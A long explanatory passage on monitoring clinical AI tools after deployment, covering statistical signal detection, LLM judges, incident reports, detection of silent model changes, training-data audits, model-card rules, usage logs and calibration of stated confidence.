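The corrected fault rate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If clinicians had estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 sound notes, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.5% and 4.5%. With 382 flags, the corrected fault rate could then be anything from zero to 2.8%. The estimated change from one month to the next is much more reliable, because the same error in the false-alarm rate affects both months and mostly cancels out.

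It cancels only if the judge stays the same. Suppose an update raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 4% while the scribe's fault rate remains at 1%. The judge now flags 85 faulty notes and 396 sound ones. The total of 481 is higher than when faults doubled, even though care has not changed. The formula gives a fault rate of 2.2% if it still uses the old false-alarm rate, and the correct 1% if it uses the new one.

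Vendors can change a model's internals without customers knowing, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. A hospital can detect such a change in the judge by running it every month on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already checked. On 2,000 sound notes, the old version of the judge would flag about 60 and the new one about 80. Since the notes are identical, the scribe cannot be responsible for the difference.

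### Sudden changes and slow ones

A control chart is the simplest way to decide when a monthly count is unusual. The hospital plots each month's flags around the normal level of 382 and investigates any count more than three standard deviations away (below about 325 or above about 439). If nothing changes, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 months. If faults double, it has about a seven-in-eight chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

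Control charts are much worse at detecting small, lasting changes. Suppose the fault rate rises from 1% to 1.25%, and all the extra faults are trivial, such as misspelled names. The expected count would rise by about 20, to 402, well within the limits. The chart would take about three years, on average, to raise an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart detects such a change sooner by adding up small excesses. Each month, the hospital takes the number of flags, $x_t$, subtracts a figure slightly above the normal level, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

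$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+x_t-392)$$

Here 392 is the normal count plus half a standard deviation. The cumulative total triggers an alarm when it passes 96, which is five standard deviations. In a normal month the total tends to fall back toward zero. After the rise to 1.25%, it grows by about 10 a month and passes 96 after about nine months. The control chart usually detects a sudden doubling of faults sooner, because the cumulative total takes two months to reach 96. A hospital can easily run both.

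Whether a slow rise in trivial errors deserves a response depends on its cause. A change in frequency fits the regulators' definition of a signal, but they also consider how serious the event is. Misspelled names might justify only a message to the vendor. But if the scribe misspells names because its speech recognition has become less accurate, it may soon get the name of a drug wrong.

Waiting for the end of the month also delays detection. But a manager who checks repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test will get too many false alarms. If nothing changes, 12 monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A sequential test allows for repeated checks. For example, a test of whether the fault rate has doubled from 1% to 2% adds 0.194 to a score for every flagged note and subtracts 0.0086 for every unflagged one. These amounts depend on how much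 more or less likely each result is if the rate has doubled. The manager concludes that it has doubled if the score rises above 2.89, and that it has not if the score falls below −2.25.

Those limits allow about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubling. If faults have doubled, the test needs about 2,800 notes on average, or just over a week's worth. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need about 5,100.

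More elaborate statistics do not always help. Outside medicine, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential tests with a single threshold for detecting a bad answer while a model was still writing it. On math problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong answers, but the threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through the answer. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between these methods. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong answers using scores from a specialist checking model, but only about half using the writing model's own word probabilities. The guarantees on false alarms also assume that new cases resemble the labeled examples used to set the threshold, which may stop being true when a hospital's patients or software change.

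### The cost of watching many tools and patient groups

A hospital with 20 AI tools might monitor each one overall and in nine patient groups, using 200 charts. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone would produce six or seven false alarms a year. That may be tolerable, but limits at two standard deviations would produce about nine a month.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. To keep the combined false-alarm rate of all 200 charts as low as that of a single chart, the hospital would have to set the limits at about 4.35 standard deviations. With those limits, the chance that a doubling of faults would raise an alarm in any one month would be slightly under 50%, even with 10,000 notes a month.

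A rise in faults is harder to detect when it affects a small group of patients. If 5% of the notes concern patients who speak through an interpreter, the judge reads 500 of their notes a month. As in the earlier sample of 500, a doubling of faults in this group could not be detected from a single month of notes. The hospital would need to combine about ten months of notes before the expected rise reached three standard deviations. By then, the scribe would have produced about 50 more faulty notes about these patients than at the old rate.

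Drug regulators have tested this trade-off on their own data. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that analyzing subgroups separately improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but warns that small ones may not benefit. It advises organizations to test a detection system on the database they will use it with, and to retest as the database changes. It probably makes sense for hospitals to choose a few patient groups in advance, based on where errors would do the most harm, and to treat an alarm in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

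### Pooling evidence by shared capability

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring language models by capability instead of by task. Conventional monitoring assumes that a model was trained for one job on one population and that its performance will deteriorate as that population changes. A general-purpose language model was not trained for a particular clinical task, but hospitals use the same ability, such as summarizing, in several products. If the model has a weakness in summarizing, all of those products may share it.

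In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarize hospital stays, write visit notes and draft discharge instructions. Each task produces only occasional flags for missing information. When the hospital pools the flags, it finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes them in all three tasks by shortening the input.

The statistical benefit of pooling can be large. Suppose each of the three products generates 3,000 documents a month and the judge has the same error rates as before. If faults double in all three, the rise is 2.3 standard deviations for each product, which is below the usual limit, but 4.1 for the pooled data. If faults double in only one product, pooling reduces the rise to 1.4 standard deviations because the other two products add noise. Hospitals would therefore need to keep the separate charts too, which adds to the number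 of alarms.

Pooling also makes it harder to tell a faulty product from a faulty judge. If one judge reads all three kinds of document, an update that raises its false-alarm rate will increase flags in all three at once, just as a weakness in the shared model would. Kellogg and colleagues say that judges need their own validation and oversight. They leave the thresholds for action and the frequency of checks to future work, and they expect very high-risk uses to need task-specific monitoring as well. They make a good case for looking across products, but they don't yet have results from a hospital to support it.

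### When clinicians' responses change the data

Flags from a judge are one source of evidence. Another is how often clinicians correct or override a tool, which hospitals can count without extra reading. But a falling override rate is ambiguous, like the rising agreement among trainee radiologists in the FAMOS study.

Suppose clinicians used to correct 8% of a scribe's drafts and now correct 4%. At first, 10% of drafts were faulty and clinicians caught 80% of the faults. There are at least two ways to reach the new figure:

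| What changed | Faulty drafts | Share of faults that clinicians catch | Drafts corrected | Faulty notes left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The scribe improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Clinicians became less careful | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but one has six times as many faulty notes in the record. To tell them apart, the hospital needs someone to compare a random sample of the drafts with recordings of the visits. A fall in overrides is a reason to do that check, so it can count as a safety signal even though it may be good news.

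Clinicians can also stop responding to a tool because it is wrong too often. *IHI's AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted readmissions for heart failure. It scored well on the standard measure, but most of the patients it marked as high-risk were not readmitted. The post warns that if a team gets ten alerts a week and only one or two are right, it will soon ignore them all.

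When clinicians respond to alerts, a good tool can appear to get worse. El Arab and colleagues cite a study of successful models in which this happened. Suppose a sepsis tool raises alerts for 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Clinicians treat them and prevent 20 cases. The records show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 20% when it was really 40%.

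If an AI judge flags a note and a clinician corrects the note before a reviewer reads it, the reviewer finds nothing wrong and records a false alarm. Hospitals can avoid this by saving the original draft and giving reviewers that version.

### Studying AI outputs as epidemiologists study disease

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a way to find patterns in such data at a much larger scale. Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism, and Tempest-Walters argues that institutions could likewise identify risky kinds of AI output without understanding the model. For each exchange between an expert and an AI system, software would record eight fields:

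- the task, the AI system's recommendation and its stated reasons
- how serious a wrong recommendation would be
- an LLM judge's scores for how well the recommendation fits policy and how well the reasons fit the evidence
- whether the expert overrode the recommendation, and what the expert chose instead

With thousands of records, a hospital might find that one type of cancer recommendation often conflicts with its policy, or that specialists regularly replace one suggested drug with another.

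So far, the proposal has had only a small demonstration. A judge built on Google's Gemini scored treatment plans that two GPT models and a board of specialists wrote for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When it scored the same plans again, the intraclass correlation between the two runs was 0.83 for policy and 0.77 for evidence. These figures show that the judge is fairly consistent, but they don't measure whether its scores are correct. GPT-4's plans scored slightly higher than the specialists' on evidence. Tempest-Walters attributes this partly to the specialists' brief reasons and partly to their use of treatments whose supporting evidence was outside the guideline given to the judge.

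The comparison with smoking also has a weakness. Doll and Hill's measure of harm, lung cancer, did not depend on what they had recorded about smoking. Here, the expert sees the judge's scores before deciding whether to override, so a low score can itself cause an override. Experts may also examine high-stakes cases more closely and therefore override them more often. Tempest-Walters acknowledges both problems and plans to test the scores mainly against later outcomes. Outcomes are a better test, although clinicians' responses change them too, as the sepsis example shows.

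The proposed software adds a further bias because it prompts the expert to override an output only if at least one of the two scores is low or medium. It records an output with two high scores as not overridden, so if the judge gives a dangerous recommendation high scores, the error will not appear in the override data. A hospital using the software would need to let experts override any output and have them review a random sample without seeing the scores.

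### What reports to the FDA show

Incident reports are the oldest source of safety signals for medical devices. In the United States, they go to the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a set of 823 AI devices. Two product types, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper also says that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them, but its breakdown contradicts this, because the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

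The reports contain little of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Both reports classified as deaths concerned glucose monitor users whose deaths, according to the reports, had no known connection with the device. One injury report concerned a heart scan analysis that was wrongly negative, which the maker traced to a human analyst's mistake.

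AI's role was also hard to identify in other studies. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 25% potentially related to AI, while another 35% contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarizes an analysis of 266 safety events, 82% of which involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and another 66% could have led to harm.

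Counts of reports are hard to interpret without knowing how often people use a device. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, describes the TruDi system for guiding sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. If the later reports cover about four years, the annual number rose roughly ninefold.

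That is a safety signal by the drug regulators' definition, because the timing suggests a possible link with the AI and the reported injuries are serious. It does not establish that the AI was at fault, since wider use of the system or publicity could also have increased reports. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there is "no credible evidence" of a link between the AI and the injuries. An investigator would first need to know how many operations used the system each year, and whether the reported failures involved functions that the update changed.

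Some faults never lead to a report because no single case looks wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. One healthy patient with an 80% score is not proof of a fault, since one in five such patients should be healthy if the score is accurate. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 scores with the diagnoses. Doctors may also stop using an unhelpful tool without telling anyone, since being unhelpful is not a reportable malfunction.

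The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing in either source for 826 of them, but makers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all 43 recalled devices.

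Reports still contain useful information. The recall rate was 2.7% for devices with no reports or safety notices and 50% for the 16 devices with both. That difference may partly reflect the fact that makers issue safety notices when they correct a problem, so the same decision can lead to both a notice and a recall. Even so, the study gives regulators a reason to look closely at devices with reports, though they can't assume from it that the others are safe.

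A hospital can estimate how likely it is to receive no reports while a problem continues. In the earlier example, the scribe produces 100 faulty notes a month. If clinicians report 2% of them, the hospital should expect an average of two reports a month, and none in about one month in seven.

### A trend in 107 comments

User feedback has the same limitations, even when the developer collects it carefully. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI scribe that turns a recorded visit into structured entries in the health record. Several of the team work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. Clinicians using it with real patients submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while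 the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The team presents this as evidence that its process of collecting feedback and fixing problems works.

Those percentages may come from very few comments, perhaps as few as 14 in September (11 about errors) and 20 in December (6 about errors). Even with so few comments, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 75 comparisons if every comment were independent. The comments probably were not independent, because one frustrated clinician can submit several.

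A more serious problem is that the share of comments reporting errors doesn't measure how often errors occur. If those 11 error reports came from 1,000 visits and the later 6 from 300, reported errors per visit would have nearly doubled while their share of the comments fell. The share would also fall if dissatisfied clinicians stopped using the scribe or stopped complaining. The team argues that continued feedback shows continued engagement, but the remaining users could be the ones who liked the scribe. The team acknowledges that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent the scribe's most engaged users.

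In a separate evaluation of seven versions on 823 cases, Hyperscribe's median score rose from 84% to about 95%, using scoring criteria that clinicians had written or checked. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and data formats, all scored about the same. Scores rose with the fifth, when the team switched to newer language models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than their own changes to prompts and formats. Some fixes, such as clearer recording controls, would not have affected these scores but may still have helped clinicians.

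The comments were most useful for finding specific faults. One clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions for recognizing speakers, rewrote those instructions and changed its speech recognition provider. Only eight of the 107 comments concerned this kind of mistake. That was too few to measure how often it happened, but enough to count as a safety signal, because a signal only has to justify an investigation.

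For the same reason, the team's monthly percentages would be a poor guide to what to investigate. The team's list of investigation outcomes gives "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as an example of a problem that needs extended research. A comment reporting that one patient's information had appeared in another's record would need an immediate response, but in the percentages it would count the same as a complaint about the scribe's writing style.

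## Confirming how a clinical AI was developed, trained and used

Hyperscribe's developers could link its higher scores to a new language model because they had switched models themselves. A hospital that buys a scribe often has only the vendor's account of which model is running, how the developer built the tool and what data went into its training.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant, a tool built on a language model that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends emergency care, a clinic visit or rest at home. The vendor says that the tool still runs version 2.1, which the hospital tested in March, and that its training data represent American adults. The hospital tells its board that staff use the tool only for adults, as the vendor intended. Outputs can help to check some of these claims much more than others:

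| Claim | What outputs can show | What it takes to confirm the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tool still runs version 2.1 | That something has changed since an earlier date | Access to the model that is running, or a reliable release record |
| The training data represent American adults | That the tool does badly on some group, or has memorized a particular record | The training data, or a trustworthy description of them |
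| Staff use the tool only for adults | Very little, since the same advice could be for anyone | A log of each use |

### Detecting a silent change of model

Silent changes to a language model can be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

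Many image-reading models always give the same score for the same scan, so the monthly rerun of fixed cases suggested earlier for checking a judge is enough to detect a change in them. Language models' answers vary between runs, so the hospital needs a statistical test to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

An earlier paper from the same group, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues' *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), describes a very cheap one. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times on each of two dates and asks for a single token in reply. For each token $i$, the tester averages the log probabilities on each date, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and then averages the differences over all $n$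 tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.29, S is 0.06. To check whether chance could explain that, the tester pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the model has probably changed.

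The team compared this test with two others on 290 altered copies of five fairly small models. The alterations included further training, added noise and deleted weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In the results below, the AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
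|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two tests overlap, so the advantage in cost is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy. The AUC also summarizes performance across every possible cutoff, but a hospital has to choose one. At a cutoff with a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly testing would produce about 88 false alarms a year, while weekly testing would produce about one every two years.

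All three tests performed poorly on low-rank adaptation, a method that uses little compute to customize a model by training a small set of added weights. This limitation matters for hospitals because a vendor might well use this method to adapt a general model to medicine.

The team also tested 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the providers, at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 per service per year. New weights, new instructions or new hardware can each alter a clinical tool's outputs, but the test does not distinguish between them, so a hospital that gets an alarm still has to ask the vendor what happened.

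Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a test that detects changes to a language model using only the text of its answers. Such a test is useful because only 23% of the services that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log probabilities. The test sets the temperature to zero, so the model picks its highest-scoring token. If one token leads by a wide margin, a small change to the model does not alter the answer. If two tokens are almost tied, the model gives one on some tries and the other on the rest, and even a tiny change can break the tie. The team proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes when one token leads and almost always grows without limit when two or more tie.

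To find near ties, the tester sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method detected changes about as well as tests using log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest test that uses only text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for a related problem, in which a company that resells access to a model may be supplying a different one.

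To run these tests on a triage assistant that accepts only a symptom form, a hospital would need the vendor to give it direct access to the underlying model. It would also need results from the version it tested in March, because a test that starts in June can show only whether the model has changed since June. If the hospital had the model file, it could compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the checksum for version 2.1. But if the vendor runs the model on its own servers, a matching checksum doesn't prove that this file is producing the assistant's answers.

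### Looking for traces of training records

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. Models tend to fit their training records slightly better than similar records they were not trained on. In a simple version, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to a patient's record and compares it with the probabilities for other patients' records that the developer definitely did not use in training.

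*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports "limited but measurable" leakage in early work on models trained further on health records. Such a weak effect is more useful for testing groups of records than single records. Suppose a test flags 10% of the records that a developer used and 8% of those it did not. A flag on one patient's record is almost no evidence that the developer used it. But if a hospital tests 10,000 of its own records that the developer used and 10,000 comparable records that the developer never had, it should get about 1,000 flags against 800, a difference of five standard deviations. The comparison works only if the two sets of records are alike in every other way.

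In a memorization test, the tester gives the model part of a patient's history and checks whether it can supply the rest. But a good model can often do this for patients it has never encountered, so a correct answer doesn't prove memorization. If a history mentions type 2 diabetes, for example, the model may predict metformin because doctors usually prescribe it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes even the definition of memorization as an open problem for models trained on structured health records.

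*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tests for memorisation by comparing patients in the training data with patients held out of it. The model reconstructed histories better when given more of the record, but did about equally well for both groups. Prompts unique to one patient did not make it disclose depression more often than expected. The audit therefore found no reliable reconstruction of individual patients.

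The same audit also used canaries, which are made-up items that a tester plants in training data to see whether the model retains them. Here they were labels assigned to patients at random. Medical knowledge can't help a model predict a random label, so recalling the labels better than chance is evidence of memorization. The model retained them only weakly, and the effect was detectable only across the whole group.

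Canaries are the cleanest test of the three, but someone has to plant them before training begins. A hospital that shares records with a developer could add a few fictional patients as canaries and later test whether a product had learned from them. If it had, the hospital could show that the developer broke a promise not to train on its records. If the test found nothing, that wouldn't prove the developer kept the promise, because the audit suggests that models retain such items faintly at best.

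None of these tests would confirm that the triage assistant's training data represent American adults, because that claim is about the mix of records. Property inference, another technique from security research, comes closer because it is designed to estimate a feature of the whole training set, such as the share of patients over 80. However, researchers have not yet comprehensively studied leaks of this kind of information in medical models.

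### What poor accuracy in one group can show

Suppose the triage assistant recognizes 90% of emergencies in adults under 80, but only 24 of 40 (60%) in patients 80 or older. The margin of error for the older group runs from about 45% to 74%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The result counts against the vendor's claim that its data represent American adults.

Poor performance on older patients doesn't prove that a developer's claim to have trained its AI on enough of them is false. Heart attacks and infections often cause less typical symptoms in old age, so they may be harder to recognize however many examples the developer used. The training data might have included plenty of older patients but recorded their diagnoses badly. Nurses at the hospital might also enter fewer details for confused patients. The Stanford group could link its ensemble monitoring model's uneven performance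 to a shortage of some types of patients only because it knew what the training data contained.

A rough calculation shows how much such evidence should change a hospital's confidence in the vendor's claim. Suppose the hospital thought the claim was 80% likely to be true, and that a gap this large occurs in 20% of tools with representative training data and 60% of tools without it. Finding the gap should lower its estimate to 57%, whereas finding no gap should have raised it only to 89%. Equal accuracy is weak support for the claim because a tool can do well on older patients for other reasons, such as being built from a general model that had already learned a lot of medicine.

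### Why sampling outputs cannot confirm training

It is tempting to think that a hospital could make up for this by testing more. The argument would run as follows:

1. Training shapes how a model behaves.
2. A hospital can sample that behavior by giving the model test cases.
3. Therefore, a large enough sample can confirm how the developer trained the model.

The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The hospital could infer a tool's training from its behavior only if each kind of training produced behavior that no other kind produces. Two developers could train triage assistants on records from different countries, and both tools would learn to send patients with crushing chest pain to the emergency department. The tools might agree on every common complaint and differ only on a tropical infection that was missing from one set of records.

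Any sample also leaves most cases untested. If two models agree on 300 randomly chosen patients, they could still disagree on about 1% of all patients. At a hospital that triages 50,000 people a year, that would be 500 patients.

In 2025 experiments, Chauvin and colleagues deleted a growing share of each model's weights. A test of 100 algebra questions did not reliably detect the deletions until about one weight in 16 was gone, while comparing log probabilities detected them at about one in 1,000. A hospital that checked only whether the answers were still right would have missed many of the smaller changes.

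Knowing what was in a clinical AI's training data helps most when the hospital's future patients differ from the test cases, because it suggests where the tool might fail. When they are similar, it is reasonable to judge the tool by the quality of its advice. How the tool was developed still matters if the developer may have used patients' records without permission, however good the tool is.

A model's outputs can refute a claim about it more readily than they can confirm one. If the same version is running on the same equipment with the same instructions, its answers to a fixed set of prompts should vary only by chance. If they vary more than that, at least one of those conditions is false. A hospital can learn more this way when the claim is precise. It can test "Version 2.1, unchanged since March", but can hardly test "representative data". Outputs can sometimes confirm that a developer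 used a particular record, since a model that reproduces a long random code must have got it from somewhere, but they can't confirm what else the developer used or left out.

### Model cards and the rules on disclosure

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's design, intended use, test results and known limitations. A data sheet does the same for a dataset, including how the developer collected it and which patients it covers. Both contain only the developer's statements, but because these are in writing, a hospital can test them and hold the developer to them. The documents can also include facts that never show in the model's outputs, such as who paid for the tool.

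In the United States, the main federal disclosure rule for predictive tools in health records is about to end. The rule, HTI-1, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for health record software. It requires developers of certified software that includes predictive tools to give users information called source attributes. These include descriptions of the training data, the test data and out-of-scope uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition of predictive tools broad enough to cover any software that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation.

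ONC finalized the replacement, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, in October 2026. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), it removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to keep them up to date, and the related risk management requirements. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and cut only 14, but it still dropped model cards as proposed. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement is still in force in early December.

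According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC.

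ONC is probably right that few clinicians read a model card while treating a patient. But some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee these tools, and this seems a better account of the cards' purpose. A purchasing committee needs the information once, before it signs a contract. The blog Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision tools inside health records fall outside FDA device review. It advises hospitals to demand the same 31 attributes in their contracts and again with every update. This may work for a large hospital system, but a small rural hospital will have less power to insist.

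The European Union is keeping its requirements but has delayed them. Its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation covering where the training data came from and how they selected and labeled it. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, so a hospital may never see it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. Most AI medical devices come under the Act as regulated products, not standalone systems, so the 2028 date probably applies to them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

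### Logs of how staff use a tool

Model cards state what a developer intends a tool to be used for. To find out what staff do with it, a hospital needs a record of each use. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format for such records called MedLog. The software creates a record when someone calls the model and adds the output, the outcome and any comments as they become available, so a record exists even if the model crashes. For the triage assistant, a record might look like this:

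| MedLog field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event number, server, 21:14 on June 3 |
| Model | Triage assistant, version 2.1 |
| User | The nurse's identifier |
| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | "Fever for two days, stiff neck" |
| Internal artifacts | The model's reasoning and its confidence |
| Outputs | "Clinic visit tomorrow" |
| Outcomes | Admitted with meningitis eight hours later |
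| Feedback | None |

If a nurse uses a clinical AI designed for adults on a nine-year-old, nothing in the AI's advice will reveal the mistake. But a simple rule that uses record numbers to look up the age of every patient in the log would catch it. Similar rules can detect when the AI is used on the wrong ward or by staff without the right training.

Whether staff keep to other limits depends on what they type. If a hospital approved a general chatbot only for drafting letters, detecting that nurses are asking it for drug doses requires classifying their queries by topic, which a language model can do at scale. The closest evidence for this use is the Mayo Clinic judge's high agreement with physicians, since its categories took account of whether a question was within the chatbot's scope. But those were patients' questions to one surgical chatbot, and staff queries to a general tool would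 be more varied.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places, and the results mostly concern performance and workflow. In 223,840 records from 212 patients at an intensive care unit in Bern, 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The unit stopped sending those alarms to physicians. A more dangerous pattern was that the predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A tool like this is therefore less safe on a ward that orders few tests, and a hospital could not learn this from a model card that assumes regular testing.

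Usage records can also show how much people change a system's decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide in advance whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this only because a campaign group obtained the records through a lawsuit.

A log doesn't record when a doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone. Its model version number comes from the vendor's software, so if the vendor changed the model without updating that number, the log would still show 2.1. A hospital can partly guard against such unreported changes by regularly running a change test and comparing the results with the versions in the log.

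The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The record above combines a child's symptoms and diagnosis with the identity of the nurse, and MedLog's largest pilot, which predicted whether patients in New York would attend appointments, covered 791,319 people. Noori and colleagues limit the data by sampling records according to risk and setting rules for how long to keep each one. Both methods can leave a hospital without records it needs. If a hospital keeps a random 1% of records and nurses use the triage assistant on 50 children in a month, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them. Short retention can be just as harmful, as the FAMOS team found when its platform deleted monitoring data before anyone had analyzed them.

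The age rule partly avoids this problem because it needs only the patient's record number. A hospital could run it on every use and keep the full text only for the cases it flags, plus a small random sample. Classifying queries by topic is more intrusive because the classifier needs the text, and reviewers have to keep some of it to check the classifier for mistakes. Staff may also object to a log that identifies them. If they expect managers to use it for discipline, some will probably switch to tools that the hospital doesn't log.

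## Whether a clinical AI can report its own safety problems

In the sample log entry above, a triage assistant recommended a clinic visit for a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, who turned out to have meningitis. The log shows the mistake only in hindsight, and a warning from the assistant at the time would have been much more useful.

A self-report is a system's own statement about its errors, uncertainty, rule-breaking or aims. People use the term for at least four things, and the evidence for each is different:

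- **Stating uncertainty about a case.** The assistant recommends a clinic visit and gives its confidence as 60%.
- **Declining to answer.** It returns no recommendation because nobody has entered whether the patient has a rash.
- **Admitting an error or a broken rule afterward.** It reports that the protocol required a question about confusion and that it gave its advice without asking.
- **Describing a standing defect.** It reports that it tends to underrate emergencies in patients over 80.

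Most image readers and risk scores can do only the first, because their output is a label or a number. The research below therefore concerns language models. The studies of confidence and abstention used medical questions, but nearly all the studies of admissions and standing defects tested general models on nonclinical tasks.

### Stated confidence

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the triage assistant gives a confidence with each of 1,000 recommendations, and physicians later decide which ones were correct:

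| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and share correct $a_b$, then

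$$ECE=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b-c_b|$$

Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.06. A nurse who rechecked the 400 recommendations with less than 95% confidence would find 130 of the 190 errors, but would miss the other 60 because they have the highest confidence.

Good calibration alone doesn't make stated confidence useful. If the assistant stated 81% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, because 81% of its recommendations are correct. But the figure wouldn't help reviewers choose which ones to recheck.

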